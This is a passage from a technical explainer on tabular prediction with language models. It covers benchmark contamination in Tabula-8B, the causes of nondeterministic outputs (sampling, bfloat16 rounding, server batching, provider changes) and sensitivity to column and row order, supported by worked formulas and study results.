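Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the model that flags 40 patients, $p_e$ is 0.04 × 0.051 + 0.96 × 0.949 = 0.913, and kappa is about 0.41. Tabula-8B's kappa on the stroke data was zero, so it had indeed learned nothing useful there. On a dataset of space missions, though, its kappa was 0.24 even though its lift was only 0.1 points. The 39.4% therefore somewhat overstates how often the model failed completely.

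### What was in the training tables?

Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training collection for the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B was most accurate and found contamination in eight of them. The task in one dataset is to predict whether a woman was in the labour force. All 753 of its rows were in the collection, with the answers, and Tabula-8B reached 99.6% accuracy on it.

Several of the others contain share or Bitcoin prices. One task is to choose the range that contains Bitcoin's closing price on a given day. The collection included the closing price for some of the test days in up to four places. But the prompt also contains the answer. For 27 May 2019, the row gives an "adjusted" closing price of 8,805.78 dollars, and one of the four ranges runs from about 7,698 to 20,297. The adjustment is for dividends and share splits, which Bitcoin doesn't have, so the adjusted price is the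 same as the closing price. A model can therefore answer correctly by finding the range that contains the adjusted price, even if it has never seen Bitcoin prices before.

The least obvious case is a dataset of workouts on Peloton exercise bikes, where the task is to predict the day of the week from the date and other details. None of the rows were in the collection, so a search for copies would have found nothing. But 844 records in unrelated tables, such as one on transit delays in Toronto, contained both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday". The weekday of a date is close to general knowledge, and knowing it will help with new workouts too. However, Tabula-8B's accuracy of 99.4% is no evidence that it can learn from a table of workouts.

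Finding a dataset in the collection doesn't prove that the model saw it or used it. Tabula-8B trained on about 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the collection. Each row of the labour force data also lists the hours the woman worked. In the published examples, a woman with 1,640 hours is in the labour force and a woman with zero hours is not. A model could get nearly every row right from this column alone. The overlap makes the 99.6% unusable as a measure of learning, even though the overlap may not have produced that result.

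### Did training on tables help at all?

Gorla and Puduppully found that a model with no training on tables reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, the figure given earlier. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which Tabula-8B is also based on, on 50,000 general instructions and tested the resulting model, Alpaca, on the 119 datasets whose targets are categories.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean lift (percentage points) | Share of Tabula-8B's accuracy |
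|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75% |
| Most common class | 57.0% | 0 | 90% |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 | 92% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 | 100% |

Calculated from the other figures in the table, always giving the most common class achieves about 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, so the 92.2% is far less impressive than it looks. Alpaca's lift, the measure Gorla and Puduppully themselves recommend, was only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. They reply that a few datasets produce most of the difference, and that eight of the ten with the largest gaps show signs of contamination. After they excluded five contaminated datasets, training on tables still accounted for 27% of the improvement over the original Llama model, down from 31% with them included.

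The results for numerical targets are more damaging to Tabula-8B. Alpaca's mean lift was at first only 5.6 points, against 34.0 for Tabula-8B, partly because Alpaca had never seen answers in the form of ranges. Gorla and Puduppully added 10,000 such examples from 20 other datasets, and Alpaca's lift rose to 25.8. Tabula-8B was still well ahead on 12 datasets of share prices and other financial data, with 66.1 points against 48.2, but the two were level on the remaining 14, at 6.5 and 6.7 points.

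Those 10,000 examples are rows from tables, so Alpaca may have learned more from them than the form of the answer. But the comparison shows that a relatively small number of examples can replace millions of tables, except on financial data, where copies of the answers are common. It also shows that both models did poorly on ordinary numerical targets. Both are small models built on a 2024 base model, and neither result carries over to the best models of 2026.

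### The case against a large effect

Gardner and colleagues had checked for contamination themselves and found no clear effect on accuracy. They estimated that at most a third of their 329 test datasets might also be in the training data. Tabula-8B's lead over XGBoost was larger on the datasets they considered clean, and its accuracy on a dataset did not rise with the number of possible copies in the training data.

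However, they identified copies by column names, not rows, and counted a test dataset as possibly contaminated if one training table contained all of its column names. This produces false alarms, because many unrelated tables have columns such as "Date", "Open" and "Close". It also misses real copies. In the labour force data, a column called "kids618" in the test table was "k618" in the training table, so the rule would not have matched the two tables. These errors put some datasets in the wrong group, which could easily hide a real difference between the "clean" and "contaminated" groups.

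*FlexTab* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence from a different kind of model. FlexTab is a tabular foundation model trained on real tables, including many of the test datasets. The paper compares it with a version of TabPFN trained only on synthetic tables, which could not have seen any test data. FlexTab had no consistent advantage on the datasets it had trained on. But it is much smaller than a language model, and it saw each table only a few times in training, with a different column as the target each time. A language model may read the same popular file hundreds of times, with the answers always in the same column.

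Tests on data from after a model's training cutoff provide the most direct evidence that accurate estimates don't require memory of the rows. The language models that Ma and colleagues tested remained about as accurate as conventional ones on six such datasets. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used 1,434 home sales in New York City from May and June 2026, which were too recent to be in any of its models' training data. The language models supplied starting assumptions about the effect of each feature, rather than price estimates, and a statistical model combined these assumptions with the data. When the researchers replaced the column names with neutral ones and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the assumptions followed the descriptions in all 20 trials. The assumptions therefore came from general knowledge about floor areas and building ages, not from memory of the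 sales.

Even a recent sale date doesn't rule out every form of leakage. A home that sold in June 2026 may have sold before, and the earlier price or an old advertisement may be in the model's training data. Removing the address from the prompt would make the model less likely to match the home to that information. For an older public table, a user can easily repeat Bordt and colleagues' comparison by changing a few irrelevant digits, removing names and ID numbers, and checking whether the error rises.

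## Does the same prompt give the same number twice?

The same prompt often gives different numbers. Someone who submits the same house description twice may get 290,000 euros the first time and 300,000 the second, even at temperature zero. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, averaging several answers reduces the variation from random sampling, but it doesn't help when the provider replaces the model.

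Repeatability is agreement between answers when the model, prompt and settings are identical. Reproducibility is agreement when stated conditions differ, such as the hardware, provider, date or user, so a claim of reproducibility means little unless it names those conditions. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models, following draft guidance on medical software from the US Food and Drug Administration. The study varied only the prompt, so its reproducibility scores don't measure agreement across hardware or dates.

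One study collected 912,000 answers to medical cases, 100 for each combination of case, prompt and model. Neither kind of agreement correlated with diagnostic accuracy, so a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Measuring the agreement

Shyr and colleagues needed elaborate scores because they were comparing the meaning of texts, but numbers are easier to compare. Suppose five identical prompts return prices of 280, 290, 290, 300 and 310 thousand euros. The range is 30 thousand euros, the standard deviation is 11.4 thousand, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 3.9%.

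The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between runs with the variation between rows. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

If the estimates for different houses have a standard deviation of 100, the ICC is 10,000 / (10,000 + 130), or 0.99. If the houses are more alike and their estimates have a standard deviation of only 10, the ICC is 0.43, even though each house's answers vary as much as before. Like R-squared, the ICC depends on which rows are in the test.

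Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, applied all these measures to numerical estimates by recent models. They showed each of 153 photographs of burns to each of three models five times, using the same prompt in a new chat each time. The models estimated what percentage of the photograph and of the patient's body the burn covered.

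| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage of the photograph** | | | |
| Median range of the five answers (percentage points) | 25.0 | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 29.6% | 35.9% | 13.4% |
| ICC | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| **Percentage of the body** | | | |
| Median range of the five answers (percentage points) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 45.7% | 43.1% | 24.4% |
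| ICC | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Which question gets more repeatable answers depends on the measure. The ranges are much smaller for the percentage of the body burned, but the median burn covered only 2.5% of the body, so a difference of one percentage point is large in relative terms. For burns, the range and the coefficient of variation are more useful than the ICC, because a doctor treats one patient at a time.

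Güler and colleagues used the models' ordinary web interfaces, which offer no control over temperature, so the figures show what a typical user gets. Photographs are harder to read consistently than table rows, though, so estimates from tables may vary less. Ratings of words do vary less. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who have language models rate words on numerical scales, reports that two runs usually correlate above 0.96. However, the correlation would be perfect even if every rating were exactly one point higher in the second run, so it can't detect a general shift.

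### Random draws

Chat products usually draw tokens at random, so two runs can differ. In the first section's example of four possible prices, two runs at a temperature of 1 have a 32% chance of returning the same price (the sum of the squares of the four probabilities).

Repeated runs are more likely to agree at a lower temperature. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports how often three runs of Mistral Large agreed when classifying texts. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, the consistency rate fell from 0.973 to 0.828 in one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 in another. The runs sometimes disagreed even at temperature 0, where there are no random draws.

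Some services also let the user set a seed, the starting point of the program that generates the random numbers. The same seed produces the same draws, but it usually can't remove variation in how a hosted model computes its probabilities, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary. Suppose the model writes "2" as the first digit if the random number is below the probability of "2", and "3" otherwise. If the random number is 0.54 in both runs, the model writes "2" when the probability is 0.55 and "3" when it drops to 0.53.

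### Rounding

Probabilities can shift because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models run in a format called bfloat16, which uses 16 bits per number, seven of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits can distinguish 128 values, so between 16 and 32 the format has steps of 16/128, or 0.125. It can represent 20 and 20.125 but nothing in between.

With such coarse steps, the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer adding 20 + 0.05 + 0.05 from left to right rounds 20.05 to 20, then does the same again, and the total is 20. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.1, and it rounds 20.1 to 20.125. A language model computes an enormous number of sums like this for every token.

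The last of these computations gives each token in the vocabulary a score $s_i$, which the model converts into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "2" has a score of 20.125 and "3" has 20, the odds of "2" over "3" are $e^{0.125}$, or 1.13 to 1. If there are no other candidates, their probabilities are 53% and 47%. If rounding lowers the score of "2" by one step and raises the score of "3" by one step, greedy decoding picks "3" instead.

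*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another run with the same prompt. The ratio of the first pair is 1.133, exactly what one rounding step of 0.125 produces, and the second pair is practically tied. A single rounding step was evidently enough to change the text.

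The effect on an estimate depends on which digit changes. If 240 becomes 340, the price rises by 100,000 euros, whereas a change in the last digit moves it by a few thousand at most. But the model generates later digits based on the earlier ones, so they can compensate for a change. In the example from the first section, greedy decoding produces 290 when the first digit is "2" and 300 when it is "3", so changing the first digit moves the price by only 10,000 euros.

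Some digits are much more likely than others to change between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small models repeatedly, varying the other prompts processed alongside, and compared token probabilities across runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. A model that is almost certain of the first digit will therefore rarely change it. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run with visible token probabilities might be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is.

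### Other people's requests

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the same prompt gives different results on the same machine, because adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same result. Something must also change the order of addition. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the programs that generate text normally avoid adding numbers in the order in which the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish, so the unpredictability of that order, a common explanation, is mostly not the cause.

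The AI company's researchers traced the cause to the way servers group requests. A server processes prompts from several users together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The number of other users' prompts therefore affects the rounding, but their text doesn't affect the answer.

To show the effect, they sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 outputs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

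Commercial services can also return different results for the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes Anthropic's documentation as stating that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

A direct estimate is only a few tokens long, so it has far fewer places where a token could change than a text about Feynman. The risk is greater if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because one changed word early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different number. Even a short answer can change between runs if two first digits are almost equally likely.

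### Other hardware and other providers

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the computing set-up affects the output when the prompt and model stay the same. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. The 12 configurations combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in bfloat16, in a more precise 16-bit format, and in FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the digits instead of bfloat16's seven.

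The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME and MATH500 are sets of math problems, and the first two models write long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | AIME, bfloat16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
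| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three of them. The MATH500 figures better show the usual effect on accuracy. The effect on individual replies was much larger. In bfloat16, over 90% of the first model's replies to MATH500 differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Either many of the differing replies reached the same answer, or the gains and losses cancelled out.

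In other tasks too, average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice which of 1,131 research records to keep for a review. The two runs had similar accuracy but disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. Two runs of numerical estimates could likewise have nearly the same mean absolute error but give different prices for particular houses. Ma and colleagues requested each estimate only once per prompt, and their five repetitions changed the rows and examples, so their results don't measure how repeatable a single estimate is.

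Using the same model through a different company can also change the output. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared two routes to each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with five runs per prompt on the same day. Only three of the 14 combinations of model and route returned identical text in all five runs of every prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so through Amazon's service but not through Anthropic's own. Several other combinations varied on at least 48 of the 49 prompts. Identical text is a strict standard for answers that include comments and quotations, but the conclusions sometimes changed too. In one case, the five runs of Claude Opus 5.5 produced one verdict that a document met a requirement, one that it did not, and three that this could not be determined.

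Smaller models may give more consistent answers. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks at temperature zero. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were fully consistent, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b was consistent in only two of 16 runs (12.5%). The models also ran on different services, so size may not explain the difference.

### Updated and withdrawn models

A provider can change a model without changing its name, or change the hidden instructions that a chat product adds to every prompt. Users see only that the same prompt now gives a different number. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of medical advice from free chatbots, lists both changes among the reasons later investigators may get different answers, and calls its results a snapshot. It did not measure how much such changes affect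 the answers.

Fu and colleagues mention that sending a provider the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the outputs with the original model's can reveal some substitutions, such as a switch to a cheaper or less precise version. The comparison requires outputs from before the switch, though, and ordinary variation between runs makes small changes hard to spot.

If a provider withdraws a model, no one can repeat experiments that used it. OpenAI, for example, has retired the GPT-3 models that Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned for regression on tables in 2022. Their GPT-J results can still be checked because anyone can download that model.

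### Equally good models that disagree

Fine-tuning adds variation before anyone sends a prompt. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the rows, so a different seed leads to slightly different parameters. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned the T0 model 40 times on the same rows, changing only the seed. They did this for six classification datasets and three sizes of training set, and compared models of similar accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test rows on which at least two of the models disagreed.

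| Dataset | 64 training rows | 128 training rows | 512 training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| German Credit | 18% | 17% | 23% |
| Diabetes | 29% | 13% | 16% |
| Bank | 11% | 15% | 14% |
| Heart | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Car | 19% | 16% | 8% |

This measure counts a row even if only one of the 40 models disagrees with the rest. Two models picked at random disagreed on only 2% to 11% of the rows. More training data made the models more accurate in most cases but did not reliably make them agree.

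The models' probabilities varied too. The gap between the highest and lowest probability for the same row averaged between 0.05 and 0.31, depending on the dataset and the number of training rows. A borrower's estimated risk could therefore depend substantially on the random seed. A high probability did not guarantee that the models agreed. Hamman and colleagues got a better warning of disagreement by slightly changing the numbers that represent a row inside one model and measuring how much the model's prediction changed.

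Conventional models have this problem too, since a random forest depends on a seed. It is easy to overlook because a fine-tuned model can give the same answer every time it is sent the same row. Repeating the test 100 times on that model won't reveal that another fine-tuned model would have given a different answer.

### Making the computation repeatable

Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, can remove most of these sources of variation. Keeping a copy of the parameters rules out silent updates and withdrawal. Running the model in FP32 makes the rounding steps 65,536 times finer than in bfloat16, so near-ties rarely flip, but according to Yuan and colleagues it takes twice the memory and twice the time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full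 FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations.

Batch-invariant routines make answers repeatable on a given machine by guaranteeing the same order of additions, but Thinking Machines Lab warns that another GPU or software version may still give a different result. The routines are also slower. In the lab's speed test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 to 55 seconds with two batch-invariant versions.

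None of this is available to someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window, but they can record the exact model version, the provider, the date, the settings, the full prompt and the unedited reply. Others can then check how the user got the number and notice when a later answer differs, though they can't rerun the prompt on a model that the provider has withdrawn.

Asking the model to write code instead of a number doesn't necessarily make the results reproducible. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), language models carried out a complete data analysis, and their regression results varied between runs even at temperature zero, possibly because the models cleaned the data differently. However, a user can save the finished program and rerun it on the same data without the language model.

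### Averaging several answers

The other approach is to accept the variation and ask several times. If the answers to a prompt have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the runs are independent, the mean of $k$ answers has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Four runs halve the random spread, and it takes 100 to reduce it to a tenth. But if the answers are wrong by an amount $b$ on average, the mean of any number of them will be too. The expected squared error is

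$$\text{expected squared error}=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

In the example with four possible prices, the mean is 292.75 and the standard deviation is 8.54. The house sold for 300, so $b$ is −7.25.

| Runs averaged | Random spread (thousand euros) | Systematic error (thousand euros) | Typical total error (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | −7.25 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 3.8 | −7.25 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 1.7 | −7.25 | 7.4 |
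| 100 | 0.9 | −7.25 | 7.3 |

The first few runs bring most of the benefit, and going from 25 to 100 brings almost none.

The median is often safer than the mean because an occasional absurd answer barely affects it. If five runs return 280, 290, 290, 300 and 2,900, the mean is 812 and the median is 290. More runs make both steadier, though the formulas differ slightly. They don't remove systematic error from either.

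The runs must also be independent. If the question is repeated in the same chat, the earlier answer becomes part of the prompt. At temperature zero, repeated answers are nearly identical, so there is little to average, but this doesn't make them more accurate. In this example, greedy decoding gives 290, which is further from the sale price than the average of many random draws. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may reduce random variation only by introducing a systematic error.

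Güler and colleagues tested averaging on the burn photographs. They also tried multiplying each model's averaged estimates by a constant to correct its general tendency to overestimate, always choosing the constant without using the photograph in question. These are the results for the percentage of the photograph:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of one answer (percentage points) | 18.76 | 12.30 | 7.91 |
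| Mean absolute error of the average of five | 17.82 | 10.08 | 7.67 |
| The same after multiplying by a constant | 8.42 | 8.78 | 7.38 |
| Squared error removed by averaging five | 19.9% | 38.0% | 7.1% |

By the formula above, averaging five answers removes four fifths of the random part of the squared error. The random part was therefore about 25% of the total for Gemini, 48% for GPT and 9% for Claude, and averaging more answers could not have reduced the error by more than these percentages. Multiplying Gemini's answers by roughly 0.53 reduced its error far more than averaging did. Finding such a constant requires cases with known outcomes, because repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the error that all the answers share.

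## Does the number change when only the presentation changes?

Layout sensitivity is a change in a prediction caused by a change in presentation that carries no information, such as column order. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still predict a different price for a house when its age is listed before its area.

The linear regression from the first section adds up one term per column, and a sum is the same in any order, so listing the age first doesn't change the prediction. Column order doesn't affect the fitted weights either, and the calculation doesn't use the column names. A random forest picks rows and columns at random, so reordering them can change its prediction slightly, as a new random seed would.

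"120,3,15" and "15,3,120" are different inputs to a language model, and its computation depends on which token is in which position. Column names are also tokens, so renaming a column changes the input even if the name is meaningless. Training may lead a model to treat two layouts alike, but nothing in the network guarantees it.

### Five changes that carry no information

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested this with numerical estimates. (The paper is a later draft of *Just Because You Can, Doesn't Mean You Should*, from August 2025.) They generated artificial data, which no model could have memorised, from a weighted sum of ten inputs:

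$$Y=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_i X_i+\varepsilon$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is small random noise. The inputs follow a normal distribution in one version and an exponential distribution in the other, which has only positive values and a long tail of large values. GPT-4o-mini either received 10, 20 or 500 examples in the prompt or was fine-tuned on all 4,000 training rows. The temperature was zero. The table shows the mean absolute error on 1,000 test rows.

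| Method | Known rows | Normal inputs | Exponential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 4,000 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in-context examples | 10 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in-context examples | 20 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in-context examples | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Linear regression | 4,000 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

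The noise alone causes an average error of about 0.08, so linear regression is almost as accurate as possible here. Fine-tuning came close to it. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini did better than always predicting the mean, but it was hardly more accurate with 500 examples than with 20, although 500 rows are plenty for estimating ten weights.

Liu and colleagues then made five changes, one at a time. They renamed the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. Neither set of names describes what the inputs mean, so this removes no knowledge, unlike deleting a name such as "floor area". They also shuffled the columns, rounded the values from 15 decimal places to ten, and replaced the sentences with JSON, a common data format. The fifth change was to reverse the order of the examples or, for fine-tuning, to change the random seed that determines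 the order of the training rows.

Their measure of sensitivity is the relative change in the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{|\text{MAE}_{\text{original}}-\text{MAE}_{\text{changed}}|}{\text{MAE}_{\text{original}}}$$

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with normally distributed inputs:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
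| Names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Column order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Decimal places | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Row order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The largest change, 82%, came from renaming the inputs when they were exponentially distributed and the model had ten examples. The error almost certainly rose, from 0.87 to about 1.59, the same as always predicting the mean would give. The formula ignores the direction of the change, but a fall of 82% would have left an error of 0.16, which is hardly possible with ten examples and ten unknown weights. Reversing the ten examples raised the error to 1.48.

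Telling the model that the examples were "not in any particular order" didn't eliminate its sensitivity to their order. With ten examples in reverse order, the error was still 44% higher than with the original order. With 500 examples, the instruction increased the sensitivity from 2% to 6%.

The 23.8% for the fine-tuned model is large only because its error was so small to begin with; the error changed by just 0.03. More importantly, each GPT-4o-mini figure comes from a single set of training and test data. Another draw of examples or another shuffle could have given a quite different percentage, so the table is poor evidence about which change matters most. The 82% is also an extreme case, since Llama-3-8B, the other language model in the study, had a sensitivity below 10% for every change, and renaming the inputs changed its error by less than 3%.

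### Layout or chance?

Liu and colleagues ran every original prompt twice to separate the effect of layout from ordinary variation between runs. For each test row, they compared how much the prediction differed between the two identical runs with how much it differed between the original run and the run with the changed layout. If layout had no effect, these differences would be about equal on average. The difference with the changed layout was significantly larger in all but two settings, both of which involved the fine-tuned model and tiny effects. Llama-3-8B returned exactly the same predictions when rerun, so chance can't explain any of its changes.

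Shuffling the columns changed a random forest's error by 0.01% on average, and reordering the rows changed it by 0.15%. Retraining the forest on unchanged data with a new seed changed the error by 0.14%, so the effect of row order was about the same as the forest's ordinary randomness.

### The average can hide the changes

The sensitivity formula compares average errors, not predictions. Suppose a model estimates the prices of two houses (in thousands of euros) with the columns in two different orders:

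| House | Actual price | Estimate, first order | Estimate, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 320 | 290 |
| 2 | 400 | 390 | 420 |
| Mean absolute error | | 15 | 15 |

The sensitivity is 0%, but each estimate moved by 30,000 euros, twice the average error. The opposite can't happen, because an error can't change by more than the prediction itself:

$$|\text{MAE}_{\text{original}}-\text{MAE}_{\text{changed}}|\le\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i^{\text{original}}-\hat y_i^{\text{changed}}|$$

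The published percentages are therefore lower limits on how far the predictions moved. The 82% means that they moved by at least 0.72 on average, but the 0.1% for column order with 20 examples gives almost no information about the size of the movement.

### What the attention pattern suggests

Attention scores are weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to computing the next one. In Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues added up the scores between the tokens of the predicted number and each part of the prompt. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, and so did the first and last columns within each example. When they shuffled the columns, the first and last positions still received more attention, even though they now held different columns.

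This could explain why row and column order matter, but it doesn't readily explain the effect of new names or fewer decimals, which leave every column where it was. The evidence is also only descriptive, because a high attention score doesn't prove that a token changed the answer. To test the explanation, someone would have to even out the attention and see whether the sensitivity disappeared.

TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, doesn't read column names, and its designers tried to make row and column order irrelevant. But when Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated datasets, shuffling the columns still changed its error by an average of 2.8% with ten examples and 0.75% with 4,000. They argue that even a small difference is unacceptable, and compare it to a calculator giving a different sum when the numbers are entered in a different order. That is fair in principle, but choosing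 GPT-4o-mini over TabPFN would increase the error far more. With 500 examples and exponential inputs, TabPFN's error was 0.10 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.78.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain that TabPFN version 2 is sensitive to column order because it processes columns in groups and adds a learned position signal to each group. When they set the weights behind this signal to zero, swapping the columns within a pair or reordering the pairs no longer had any effect, and accuracy on their benchmark stayed the same. Mitra, a competing model, has no position signals and ignores column order by design. A language model can't simply do without position information, because word order matters in ordinary text.

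### Do newer models still have the problem?

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B date from 2024 and were small even then. The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models is *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026), which covers classification rather than numerical estimates. It tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, on 3,481 rows from ten datasets. Four of the seven are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

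Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23% of the answers. Switching from a bare list of values to sentences, JSON or another format changed 12% to 21%, about ten times as many as the open-weight models changed when given the same prompt again. Roughly a third or more of each model's answers changed under at least one of six rewrites of the table. GPT-6 Luna's share of 43% includes random variation, because it ran at temperature 1. Yet the models' overall scores changed by at most seven points, and in some cases by less than one, because the changed answers were right about as often as wrong.

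These results make it likely that layout still affects numerical estimates, but they don't show by how much. A small shift in a model's probabilities changes a predicted category only when the row is a borderline case, but it could change a numerical estimate for any row, perhaps by very little. Renaming columns had the largest effect in the older experiment, but Zhang and colleagues didn't rename any, so that effect remains untested on these models.

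Studies of question answering on tables also find that layout matters, but they differ on how it affects average accuracy. In *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), randomly shuffling rows and columns lowered Gemini 2.5's score from 0.88 to 0.68 and GPT-4o's from 0.95 to 0.78 on one dataset. On another, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. Reversing the columns usually lowered scores more than reversing the rows, possibly because it rearranges the text within every row.

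*The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2025) tested 14 older models on tables presented in 35 layouts each. Shuffling had no consistent effect on the average score, and no format was best overall. But even for the most robust model, the gap between the best and worst score on the same question averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap grows with the number of layouts tested, so it overstates what a user would see after a single change.

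### Measuring it on one's own table

A user can measure layout sensitivity with a few dozen rows, even if their outcomes are unknown. The first step is to send each prompt several times unchanged, in separate chats, and calculate the standard deviation of the answers for each row. The second is to send each prompt in several random column orders, using the same order for the examples and the new row, and calculate the standard deviation again. The second figure contains both kinds of variation, so the part due to layout is

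$$\sigma_{\text{layout}}=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{orders}}^2-\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}$$

If the estimates for a house have a standard deviation of 5,000 euros between identical prompts and 13,000 between column orders, layout accounts for a standard deviation of 12,000 (√(13,000² − 5,000²)). These figures are rough when there are few runs, but averaging the variances over many rows makes them steadier. Comparing the estimates with known outcomes also shows whether one layout is more accurate.

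The changes must not add or remove information. Replacing "floor area" with "X1" removes information, and so does shuffling rows whose order reflects time. Even column order may carry a little information. Tabula-8B became slightly less accurate when the columns were shuffled, and Gardner and colleagues suspected that people tend to arrange columns in a helpful order.

Random orders may also put the same column first several times. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, avoid this problem for lists of answer options by using as many orders as there are options, with each option appearing once in every position. For the house, three column orders are enough: area, bedrooms, age; bedrooms, age, area; and age, area, bedrooms. The largest gap among the tested orders is only a lower limit, because an untested order may produce a larger one.

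### Averaging over column orders

The same orders can also make the estimate steadier. If $f(\pi x)$ is the estimate with the columns of row $x$ in order $\pi$, the average over all possible orders of $K$ columns is

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi} f(\pi x)$$

The average prediction over all column orders doesn't depend on the original order, because shuffling the columns only rearranges the terms of the sum. Any variation between identical runs remains. Three columns have six orders, but ten have 3,628,800, so in practice a user can average over only a few random orders, and the result still depends somewhat on which ones are drawn.

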